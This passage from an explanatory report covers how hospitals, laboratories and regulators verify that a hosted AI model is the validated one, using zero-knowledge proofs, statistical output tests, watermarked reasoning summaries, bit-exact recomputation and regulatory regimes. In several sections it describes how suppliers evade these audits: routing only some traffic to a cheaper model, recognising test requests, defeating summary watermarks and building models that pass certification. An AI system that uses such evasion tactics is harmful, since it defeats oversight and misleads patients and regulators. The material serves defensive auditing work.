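where *W* is the weights and *r* is a long random number. The supplier cannot later find different weights that fit *c*. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses, for example that the supplier is selling an unmodified free model.

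Kroll, Huey and colleagues gave an early account of this approach in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article about automated decisions by governments and companies. An agency would commit to its decision rule in advance and could later prove that it had applied the rule to every case, without having to publish it.

For the hospital, the process would be:

1. The laboratory receives *W* and *r* in confidence, checks that they give *c*, and signs a statement that its test results apply to *c*.
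2. The hospital sends an X-ray, *x*.
3. The supplier returns the result, *y*, with a proof of this statement: "I know a *W* and an *r* that give *c*, and running the model with *W* on *x* gives *y*."
4. The hospital checks the proof using only *c*, *x* and *y*.

The proof is called *zero-knowledge* because the hospital learns nothing about *W* except that the statement is true.

To make such a proof, the supplier's software writes the model's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. It encodes all the intermediate results in *polynomials*, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. If the calculation is correct, certain polynomials must be equal. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so the hospital's software can test them at one random point. If that point is chosen from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false calculation would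 pass about once in 3 × 10³² attempts. This check takes far less work than running the model. Random values mixed into the polynomials hide the model's weights.

### How long the proofs take

Generating a proof still takes much longer than running the model. *zkComposer* (2026) measured 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token answer with the zkGPT system, on a machine that generated the answer in less than a tenth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 341 times as long as running the model without a proof, for a model with 7 billion weights.

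The table combines results from that paper with others from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), *Sable* (2026) and *FlashProve-Next* (2026). The hardware differs, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Amount proved | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | VGG-16, an image model | 1 image | 2.2 seconds |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1 token | 150 seconds |
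| DeepProve | 270 million weights | 1,024 tokens | 21 minutes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | About 16–25 seconds, calculated from its rate per weight and token |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses only some | The model's reading of an input | About 72 times the normal time per GPU |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM, more than ten times the figure in the table for the same system and model size.

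Sable is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs may reveal something about the weights. FlashProve hides the weights and shows that a model's size alone no longer rules out such proofs. But *FlashProve-Next* points out that the proofs from these systems concern a substitute for the model that companies serve. FlashProve, for example, uses a whole-number version of 4-bit weights and does not cover hidden system prompts. The laboratory would therefore have to validate the whole-number version, and the supplier would have to use that version for patients.

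*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as a product. It concluded that the method still needs research and development because of the cost.

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed by proving less. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the supplier commits to the whole calculation but proves only some of the model's layers, chosen at random. The researchers tested this on models with up to 70 billion weights, but ran the largest only once. If the supplier swapped the whole model, checking nearly any layer would reveal it. If the supplier altered one layer out of 80 and the proof covered eight, each answer would have a 10% chance of revealing the change. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further and reveals only a path of individual values through the network.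 Making the commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, but the security assumptions are weaker and each proof shows the customer some of the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs are closer to practical use for the hospital's X-ray models, which have only about 7.5 million weights each. The 2.2 seconds for VGG-16 are encouraging, but researchers usually prove a version that takes images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a 320 × 320 X-ray has 100 times as many pixels. If the time grew in proportion, each X-ray would take nearly four minutes per model, or more than seven for both.

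The supplier could return the result immediately and send the proof later, so the triage queue would not have to wait. The hospital could also request proofs for only some X-rays, chosen at random after it has the results. If the supplier had used a different model for 1% of X-rays, and that model's scores differed from the committed model's, 300 random requests would give a 95% chance of catching the substitution. On these assumptions, making the 300 proofs would take one machine about a day and a half.

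## Can a substituted model be detected from its outputs?

If the supplier hosts the software and provides neither attestation nor proofs, the hospital can check only the model's outputs. For the X-ray model, staff can resend images that the laboratory has already scored, and the scores should agree apart from rounding. The language model that drafts reports is harder to check because it usually picks each token partly at random, so even the approved model can write a different draft every time.

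Asking a model for its name doesn't help much in detecting substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but not their size or number format. A system prompt that gave the model a false name often changed the reply.

Hidden substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (models offered at a particular address) from three such services, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one endpoint sold as GPT-5 behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, which is strong evidence of substitution but not proof. In *Behavioral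 Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured ten commercial services that pass requests on to other companies' models and also found silent substitutions.

### Comparing many answers

One answer rarely identifies a model, but a few hundred may. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test that much of the later research builds on. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings, and collects several answers from each. A program compares the answers to each prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same character. It then calculates

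*D* = (average match within the trusted copy's answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups).

In an invented example, pairs within each group match at 20 positions on average, and pairs with one answer from each group match at 17. Then *D* = 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. If both groups came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

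To find out whether a *D* of 6 could be due to chance, the program pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates *D* again. It repeats this 1,000 times. If only ten of the random splits give a *D* of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected a quantised or otherwise altered model 77% of the time. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but missed close relatives within the Llama family about a quarter of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies tested and passed on all its endpoints. The paper discloses this and says the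 company did not see the results before publication.

A failed test does not reveal the cause. The company might have quantised the model, added a watermark, set the temperature wrongly or used a different model.

### Substitutes that escape

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect substitution by a supplier trying to hide it. Quantised models were hard to detect. Classifiers trained to distinguish their text from the original model's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although earlier research had separated unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks did not help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

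A supplier can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, Gao's test flagged a substitution about as often as it would if there were none. Cai and colleagues found that, for smaller models, the test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantised version. Gao and colleagues had reported a much higher detection rate. If the tester uses well-known exam questions, the supplier can recognise them and send only those to the right model.

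Some services return the probability of each token along with the text. These probabilities depend more directly on the weights than the text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available without special hardware. But they vary slightly between GPUs and software versions, and the supplier can stop providing them.

### Telling honest changes from substitution

An honest supplier may change the temperature or add a system prompt, and then the answers change even though the weights do not. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this. It needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, and works in four steps:

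1. The tester sends the service 200 different prompts and runs each answer through the copy, to measure how improbable its tokens are compared with the model's usual text.
2. A different temperature makes all the answers more or less surprising together, so the program finds the temperature at which the average answer looks normal.
3. It counts the answers that are still extremely surprising. Answers from another model are likely to be among them.
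4. It compares the count with a limit, set by running the real model in 16 to 19 permitted configurations.

The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. An adapted version of Gao's test, with the same allowance for honest changes, detected no substitutions in the two comparisons the researchers tried. However, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitute in one comparison, where it was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

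In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in coding agents, which are AI services that read, edit and run code. They ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations, without substituting another model, and applied six existing tests. Three of the tests, including Gao's, raised a false alarm in every audit with the model's reasoning mode switched off. In that mode, the model works through a problem before answering.

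When Lu and colleagues compared services with the default configuration only, collecting more evidence raised the average false alarm rate, from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. This happened because the configurations do behave differently, and a larger sample makes the difference clearer.

Accepting larger differences doesn't solve the problem, because some permitted changes affect behaviour more than a substitution does. A tolerance wide enough for all nine configurations missed three altered versions of the model: an official 4-bit version, one with a small edit to its weights, and one that no longer refused harmful requests.

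With the CertClaim method, the supplier claims that the service is model *M* running in one of a list of permitted configurations. Each entry specifies the sampling settings, reasoning mode, system prompt and number format. The tester runs the real model in every listed configuration and compares the service with each. For each configuration, CertClaim calculates a *p-value*, the probability that an honest service in that configuration would give results at least this unusual. It rejects the claim only if every p-value is 5% or less.

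This rule limits false alarms. If an honest service uses the third configuration, the program can reject it only when the third p-value is 5% or less, which happens at most 5% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the supplier uses the same listed configuration throughout the audit.

A single configuration must also account for all the evidence. A 4-bit model might match the real model's tool use in one configuration and its word choice in another, but CertClaim would still reject it because neither configuration matches both.

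Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim and older detection methods on eight model claims in 18 settings. CertClaim's false alarm rates were statistically consistent with the 5% limit in all 18, although the measured rate in one was 7.1%. No older method met that standard in more than 12. Given a randomly chosen substitute and a randomly chosen honest service, CertClaim rated the substitute more suspicious 99.2% of the time, compared with less than 77% for each older method. It did worse on models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. If the supplier sent a quarter of the traffic to a cheaper model, one batch of tasks was enough to detect this in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the model.

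For a medical product, the list should contain only configurations that the laboratory has validated. If a supplier switches off reasoning in a validated release, it has made a substitution and the alarm is correct, even though a coding service may be free to make the same change.

### A hidden signal in reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a hidden mark in these summaries. A trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own list of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The supplier has to cooperate by running the add-on, but doesn't see the list.

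Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary. Suppose genuine 200-token summaries contain an average of 100 listed tokens, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary of that length with 70 listed tokens would be 3.75 standard deviations below the average, so the auditor would flag it.

In the main tests, the researchers used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and set the false alarm rate at 1%. On average, the method detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics questions, 100% on programming questions and 97.5% on general questions. It also detected 8-bit versions of the three larger models more than 90% of the time, but it detected the 8-bit version of the smallest model only 4% to 45% of the time, depending on the subject.

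Translating the summaries into a second language and back cut the average detection rate to 79%. In another attack, the researchers trained a substitute model to imitate genuine summaries, and in the worst case the auditor's test accepted 63% of its imitations.

A more basic weakness is that the mark covers only the summary. A supplier could use a cheap model to write the X-ray report and the approved model to write the summary, and the test would not detect the substitution.

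### Repeating the calculation

A laboratory that has the validated weights can also put the same questions to its own copy of the model and check whether the answers match exactly. Cai and colleagues tried this on 100 questions with random token choice switched off. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

Rounding is a likely reason, because the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part in parallel and then combines the totals, and the split can change with the hardware, software or batch size.

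But the order is usually predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran two standard, unmodified serving programs on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stayed the same, even on different cards at different cloud companies.

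The exception was *atomic operations*, in which several parts of the GPU add numbers to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced these to code that unpacks certain quantised weights. For one model with such weights, switching to another version of the code made the results identical again.

For the laboratory to repeat an answer, the supplier would have to record:

- the GPU model
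- the exact weights, in the number format it used
- how it divided the model among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer
- the versions of the serving program and libraries, and any custom code
- the batch size at each step

If the server reads some prompts while it writes answers to others, the supplier also has to record which stage each request was at and how long each request was. Cankaya's list covers only the arithmetic, so the laboratory also needs the full input, the system prompt and the sampling settings. The settings include the *seed*, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. *DiFR* (2025) points out that Gao's test only checks whether answers fit the model's general pattern. With the seed, the laboratory can check a particular answer.

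Most of this information rarely changes. The batch size changes often, but it adds only one number per step. The content of other customers' requests did not affect the results in Cankaya's tests, so the supplier would not have to reveal it.

The laboratory may not even need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several NVIDIA GPUs round numbers. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most of the largest models now do.

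Short answers need extra evidence to show which model produced them. If the X-ray service returned only "move up" or "leave", last year's model would give the same answer for most images, so the supplier should return the full score. For language models, Cankaya suggests a digest of the model's internal values near the end of the calculation, which the laboratory can recompute.

### How much commercial services vary

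Commercial services generally do not give customers the records needed for this. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) measured how much the services' answers vary. The models judged whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements in FDA guidance. Each answer contained a label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", with a reason and quotations from the documents.

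Suzuki sent 70 requests, five times a day for two days, to 14 commercial deployments, covering seven models through two routes each. All 14 gave differing answers to at least one request, and 12 changed at least one label. The table shows some of the first-day results as the number of requests, out of 70, for which something changed:

| Model and route | Label | Passages cited | Any text |
|---|---|---|---|
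| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random token choice probably explains much of this variation, because eight of the 14 deployments did not accept a temperature of 0. The differences are therefore not evidence of substitution, but they would make a real substitution harder to notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, then a different label for one or two requests the next day under the same model name, and a customer could not tell whether Google had changed anything.

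On Suzuki's own server, all 700 answers were identical over the two days. The server used calculations whose results do not depend on the batch size, like those Thinking Machines Lab developed. With these calculations switched off and eight requests running at once, the text varied for 58 of the 70 requests and the label varied for five. Switching them on made the run take 18% longer.

Suzuki then made the whole process repeatable, including text extraction and document search. All 776 assessments were identical after restarts, when run in a different order, and on another machine with the same GPU model. A different GPU model changed 34 labels. Lowering the limit on how much prompt text the server processes in one step changed more than 100 answers when eight requests ran at once, so that setting belongs in the supplier's records too. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced the results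 yet, and the study did not measure whether the assessments were right.

### How many answers to check

The laboratory doesn't have to repeat every answer. If the supplier substitutes another model for a fraction *f* of answers, one random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one substituted answer is

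1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of answers substituted | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small fractions, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3/*f* checks. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than *n*, but the checks must come from the period being tested. To have that chance of finding a 1% substitution within a month, the laboratory needs 299 checks from that month's X-rays.

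Regenerating a language model's answers to check them takes more computing power, but not a prohibitive amount. Based on Cankaya's estimates, checking 3,200 long answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take at least 30 server processors and no GPUs.

The formula assumes that every check of a substituted answer reveals the substitution. If the service rounds its scores, and a quantised model changes only 20% of the rounded scores, substituting 1% of answers produces a visible mismatch in 0.2% of them all. The laboratory would need 1,497 checks for a 95% chance of detecting the substitution.

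The formula also requires every answer from the validated model to match. If rounding differences made 1% of those answers fail to match, 299 checks of an honest supplier would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. The formula therefore suits exact recomputation much better than comparisons of general writing style.

Most importantly, the supplier must not be able to tell which requests the laboratory will check. If it recognises half of them and answers those with the approved model, the number of checks needed to detect a 1% substitution doubles to 598. If it recognises all of them, no number of checks will detect the substitution.

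Lu and colleagues found that, after seeing ten leaked audits, a simple program recognised at least 99.6% of audits that used made-up coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those that used real problems from the same software projects as ordinary requests. CertClaim also sends some direct questions outside the coding tasks. When the real model answered half of one set of these questions, the detection rate for the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%.

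A supplier can easily recognise test X-rays if a hospital sends the same ones every month or sends them from a separate account. It is safer for the laboratory to choose real patients' X-rays at random after the results have come back. The supplier must hand over its records and digests for every answer before the laboratory chooses. Otherwise, the supplier could run the approved model on the chosen X-rays and, if the results differed only slightly, blame a mistake in its original records.

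## What do regulators require?

Regulators mostly require a result, such as control over software changes, and let each company decide how to achieve it. Few of their rules mention hashes or signatures. The company that supplies or operates the software usually checks it, and the regulator reviews the company's records.

### Medical devices in the United States

The most detailed technical advice is in FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which recommends that manufacturers design their devices to:

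- confirm that software, firmware and configuration are authentic before running them, for example by accepting only items on a signed list
- check a signature or *message authentication code* on both the software and its version number
- refuse any update that lacks this proof or fails the check
- refuse older versions unless safety makes one absolutely necessary, and log the event
- keep checking the code while it runs

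A message authentication code works like a signature, except that the same secret key creates and checks it. Signing the version number stops an attacker from relabelling an old release as a new one. If a hospital needs to return to an earlier version, FDA suggests that the manufacturer sign an authorisation for the downgrade.

FDA is less specific about code that is already running. It recommends "industry-accepted best practices" and gives intrusion detection software as an example. In the same guidance, FDA warns against relying on CRCs for security.

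The guidance is not binding. FDA uses "should" to mean that something is recommended, and a manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

The binding duty comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers *cyber devices*. These contain software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets the second condition broadly, so a USB port is enough. A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must:

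- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws
- list the device's software components

The statute does not mention hashes or signatures, or require anyone to compare the installed software with the approved version. But FDA can consider weak security when deciding whether to allow a product on the market. In one of its examples, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, FDA would probably refuse clearance. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to follow the advice, even though it is voluntary.

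FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the complete build environment and the original tests so that they can test each patch quickly.

FDA's quality regulation, which is also binding, has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. Under this standard, manufacturers must control design changes and, where appropriate, document how to verify an installation. FDA can inspect the manufacturer's records, but it does not routinely hash the copy of the software on a hospital's server. It recommends that authorised users be able to read a device's software changes electronically, which would help a hospital do its own check.

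### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an X-ray model can easily be such a change. To avoid a new application each time, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which FDA reviews together with the first version. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the same Act.

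FDA's guidance on plans for changing AI devices, reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose FDA clears version 4 of the X-ray model with a plan that lets the supplier retrain it on images from two more makes of scanner. Under the plan, each new version must detect at least 94% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, without raising more false alarms than version 4. Version 5 detects 95% and meets the limit on false alarms, so the supplier can release it without another application. Version 6 detects only 93%, so the supplier cannot release it under the plan. To offer the model for children, which the plan does not cover, the supplier must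 apply to FDA again.

With such a plan, one approval can cover several digests, including those of versions created after FDA's decision. A mismatch with version 4 therefore does not show that the hospital is running unapproved software. The hospital needs a list of every version released under the plan and a signed statement that each one passed the plan's tests. If only the supplier signs, the hospital has to trust that the supplier followed its own plan. An independent laboratory could repeat the tests and add its own signature.

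The same retraining may need much less security paperwork, because FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture and connections stay the same. The change may still be medically important.

### Medicine factories in Europe

Annex 11, the 2011 guideline on factories' computerised systems, has one sentence on changes: companies should change a system or its configuration only "in a controlled manner in accordance with a defined procedure". *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, an article for pharmaceutical quality staff, calls the annex "rather modest" on this subject. The annexes are formally guidelines, but EU law requires licensed manufacturers to comply with them, and national inspectors visit factories to check.

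In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. Its *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes the three as a single framework for computer technology in medicine manufacturing.

Two clauses in PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* deal with keeping the tested model in place. Under section 10.1, a factory must put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before using them. Staff must document each change and decide whether to test the model again, and must fully justify any decision not to. The clause also covers changes to the physical objects that the model examines. For example, if a factory uses AI to reject chipped tablets, giving the tablets a shinier coating counts as a change even though every digest still matches.

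Section 10.2 of the draft requires configuration control and "effective measures" to detect unauthorised changes. Comparing digests every night would be a sensible way to do this for files, but the draft does not specify a method or how often to check, and it does not require anyone from outside the factory to take part.

The draft covers only models that are *static* (they do not learn during use) and *deterministic* (they always give the same output for the same input). Under the draft, factories should not use other models, including large language models, for critical tasks, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft gives no guidance on small rounding differences between GPUs, so a cautious factory would fix the GPU type, software and batch size as part of the validated release.

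The ban on language models may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting the annex, held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency was reassessing the ban and wanted advice on safeguards that might make such models acceptable.

Hosted models would make section 10.2 difficult to apply. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) points out that a vendor can change the weights, system prompt or safety filters on its own schedule. A factory cannot assess a change it doesn't know about, so it first needs a contract that requires the vendor to disclose changes. Drapeau also suggests qualifying each human reviewer for a particular version of the system and a particular task. After a significant update, the factory would have to reassess the reviewer as well as the model.

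Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The draft had received about 1,300 comments. EMA's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the Commission final versions of both annexes and the documentation chapter. The Commission must then publish them, so factories may not have a final text until 2027.

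The European Commission's draft revision of Annex 11 is more specific about deployment. Before testing a system, staff would have to verify that its components were correctly installed and configured, much as they do in installation qualification. Periodic reviews would have to find unapproved changes, for example by comparing the actual configuration with the approved one. If an outside company runs the system, the factory would remain fully responsible, and the contract would have to cover how the company releases new versions and whether the factory can test them first.

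The draft mentions hashes for records, but not for the programs that create them. If someone signs an electronic record on paper, the factory can print the record's hash on the signature page so that any later change to the record can be detected. The draft also suggests using a checksum to confirm that data stayed intact when moved to an archive.

Under the draft, factories may have to install security patches for critical flaws immediately, but they must also revalidate the system after any significant change that could affect the product or its data. A factory could prepare by keeping a short set of tests ready for each critical system.

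### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law, as the hospital's X-ray software probably would. The supplier's technical documentation must identify the system's version, its relation to earlier versions, and the relevant software and firmware versions. It must also describe any planned changes and include dated, signed test reports.

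The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the supplier planned and documented at the start do not count, much as under FDA's change control plans.

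This definition depends on the effect of a change, not on whether the bytes differ. If the supplier corrected a spelling mistake in a menu, the digest would change but the old assessment would remain valid. If the supplier quantised the weights and the model then missed more collapsed lungs, the system would probably need a new assessment. A hospital that made such a modification itself could take on the supplier's legal duties.

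High-risk systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Act lets the supplier choose the technique.

Suppliers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as screening job applicants. For medical devices, the assessor is usually a *notified body*, an organisation approved by a national authority to do this work. It can obtain access to the trained model if other evidence is not enough. Under the EU's medical device regulation, it must also visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples from production or the market. A notified body could compare a sampled product's digest with the approved one, but the regulation does not require it to hash the copy running in each hospital.

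The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law agreed in 2026, known as the digital omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would take medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime, so the rules for the X-ray software could change again.

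### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Based on a risk assessment, products will have to protect programs and configuration against any change "not authorised by the user" and to report any corruption. Manufacturers will also need a secure way to distribute updates.

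The Act excludes medical devices and cars that have their own EU rules. It would therefore not cover the hospital's X-ray software, which is regulated as a medical device, but it would cover many of the computers and cameras on a factory's packaging line.

Because the user decides what is authorised, the Act offers little protection against mistakes by the user's own staff. A technician who deliberately installs an old model has authorised the change, even if the quality department never approved that model. The Act also favours automatic security updates, where they are suitable, that the user can switch off or postpone. A factory would normally want to postpone an update until it had tested it.

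### Vehicles

Car regulators already tie each approval to an identifiable set of software. UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, provides for an identification number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation under which the authority approved that part of the car. Steering comes under Regulation 79, for example, so its identifier is R79SWIN.

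The system works like this:

1. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with *integrity validation data* for each version, such as a hash or checksum.
2. Before an update, the manufacturer works out whether it affects anything that the authority approved.
3. If the update requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer obtains it and changes the number.
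4. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic socket. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer has to declare its software versions to the authority instead.

The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering and be able to verify that a component's software matches the register. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses these processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

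The number identifies an approval, not the exact bytes of the software. If the manufacturer fixes a minor bug without needing a new approval, the number can stay the same while the digest changes. The number is also only a label stored in the car. If someone altered the steering software but not the label, the car would pass an inspection that checked only the label. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect the label against unauthorised changes, but reading it doesn't check the software itself, as hashing would.

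A medical regulator could adopt the useful part of this system by giving each approved release a number shown on screen and publishing its digests. Hospital staff could then spot an outdated version by its number, and a script could run the stronger check overnight by comparing the installed software's digests with the published ones.

### General-purpose models

Developers of the largest AI models have begun to give governments access before release, but no published rule requires them to show that the model they release is the one the government tested.

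A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare concludes that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice.

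The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers record a model's digest or whether anyone checks the live service afterwards.

In 30 days, the developer might train the model further, quantise it, edit its system prompt or replace its filters, without intending to deceive anyone. The test and public versions of Llama 4 Maverick differed. The testers could sign a statement listing the digests of the weights, prompt and filters they tested, and the developer could use remote attestation to show that its servers had loaded the same versions.

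California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives outsiders some notice of major changes but does not identify the exact weights. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate models itself, including through the service that customers use. That would let it test the live model, although it is difficult to identify a model from its outputs.

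### How the rules compare

| Rule | Binding? | What has to match or stay under control | Method named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Software and settings with an authenticated release | Signatures or message authentication codes | The device itself; FDA reviews the design |
| Section 524B, United States | Yes | No explicit match; the device must be reasonably secure | None | FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence |
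| FDA change control plan | Optional, but the manufacturer must follow it to avoid a new application | Each new version with the approved plan | None | Manufacturer; FDA can inspect |
| Annex 11 (2011) | A guideline that licensed factories must follow | Changes with an approved procedure | None | Factory; inspectors review |
| Draft Annex 22 | Not yet | Model with its tested configuration | None | Factory; inspectors would review |
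| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | System with its assessment, apart from minor or planned changes | None | Supplier or notified body |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mainly from December 2027 | Programs and settings with what the user authorised | None for integrity | Usually the manufacturer |
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Vehicle software with the registered versions | Integrity data such as hashes, with no fixed algorithm | Manufacturer; approval authority audits |
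| US pre-release framework | Officially voluntary | Not public | Not public | Government tests before release |

None of these rules requires an independent party to hash the copy that a customer is running. Texas, however, requires its counties to compare hashes on their own voting machines against reference values that do not come from the vendor.

A hospital can get some of the same protection through its purchase contract. The contract could require the supplier to provide laboratory-signed digests for every release and to announce changes to any hosted model early enough for the hospital to test them first. It should also let the hospital or its laboratory read the server's storage directly, because the supplier might otherwise refuse, citing confidentiality or warranty terms.

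## If the software is identical, does the validation still hold?

The hospital could run exactly the files the laboratory tested and still get worse results. Even when the digests match, the laboratory's results apply at the hospital only if the test measured the model's real performance, the hospital's scanners and patients resemble those in the test, and the software behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

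### Building a bad model that passes

A supplier that sees the test data in advance can build a model that does well on those cases and badly on almost everything else. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) tried this against certification schemes that use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The cryptography worked as intended, and customers received the model that the auditor had tested.

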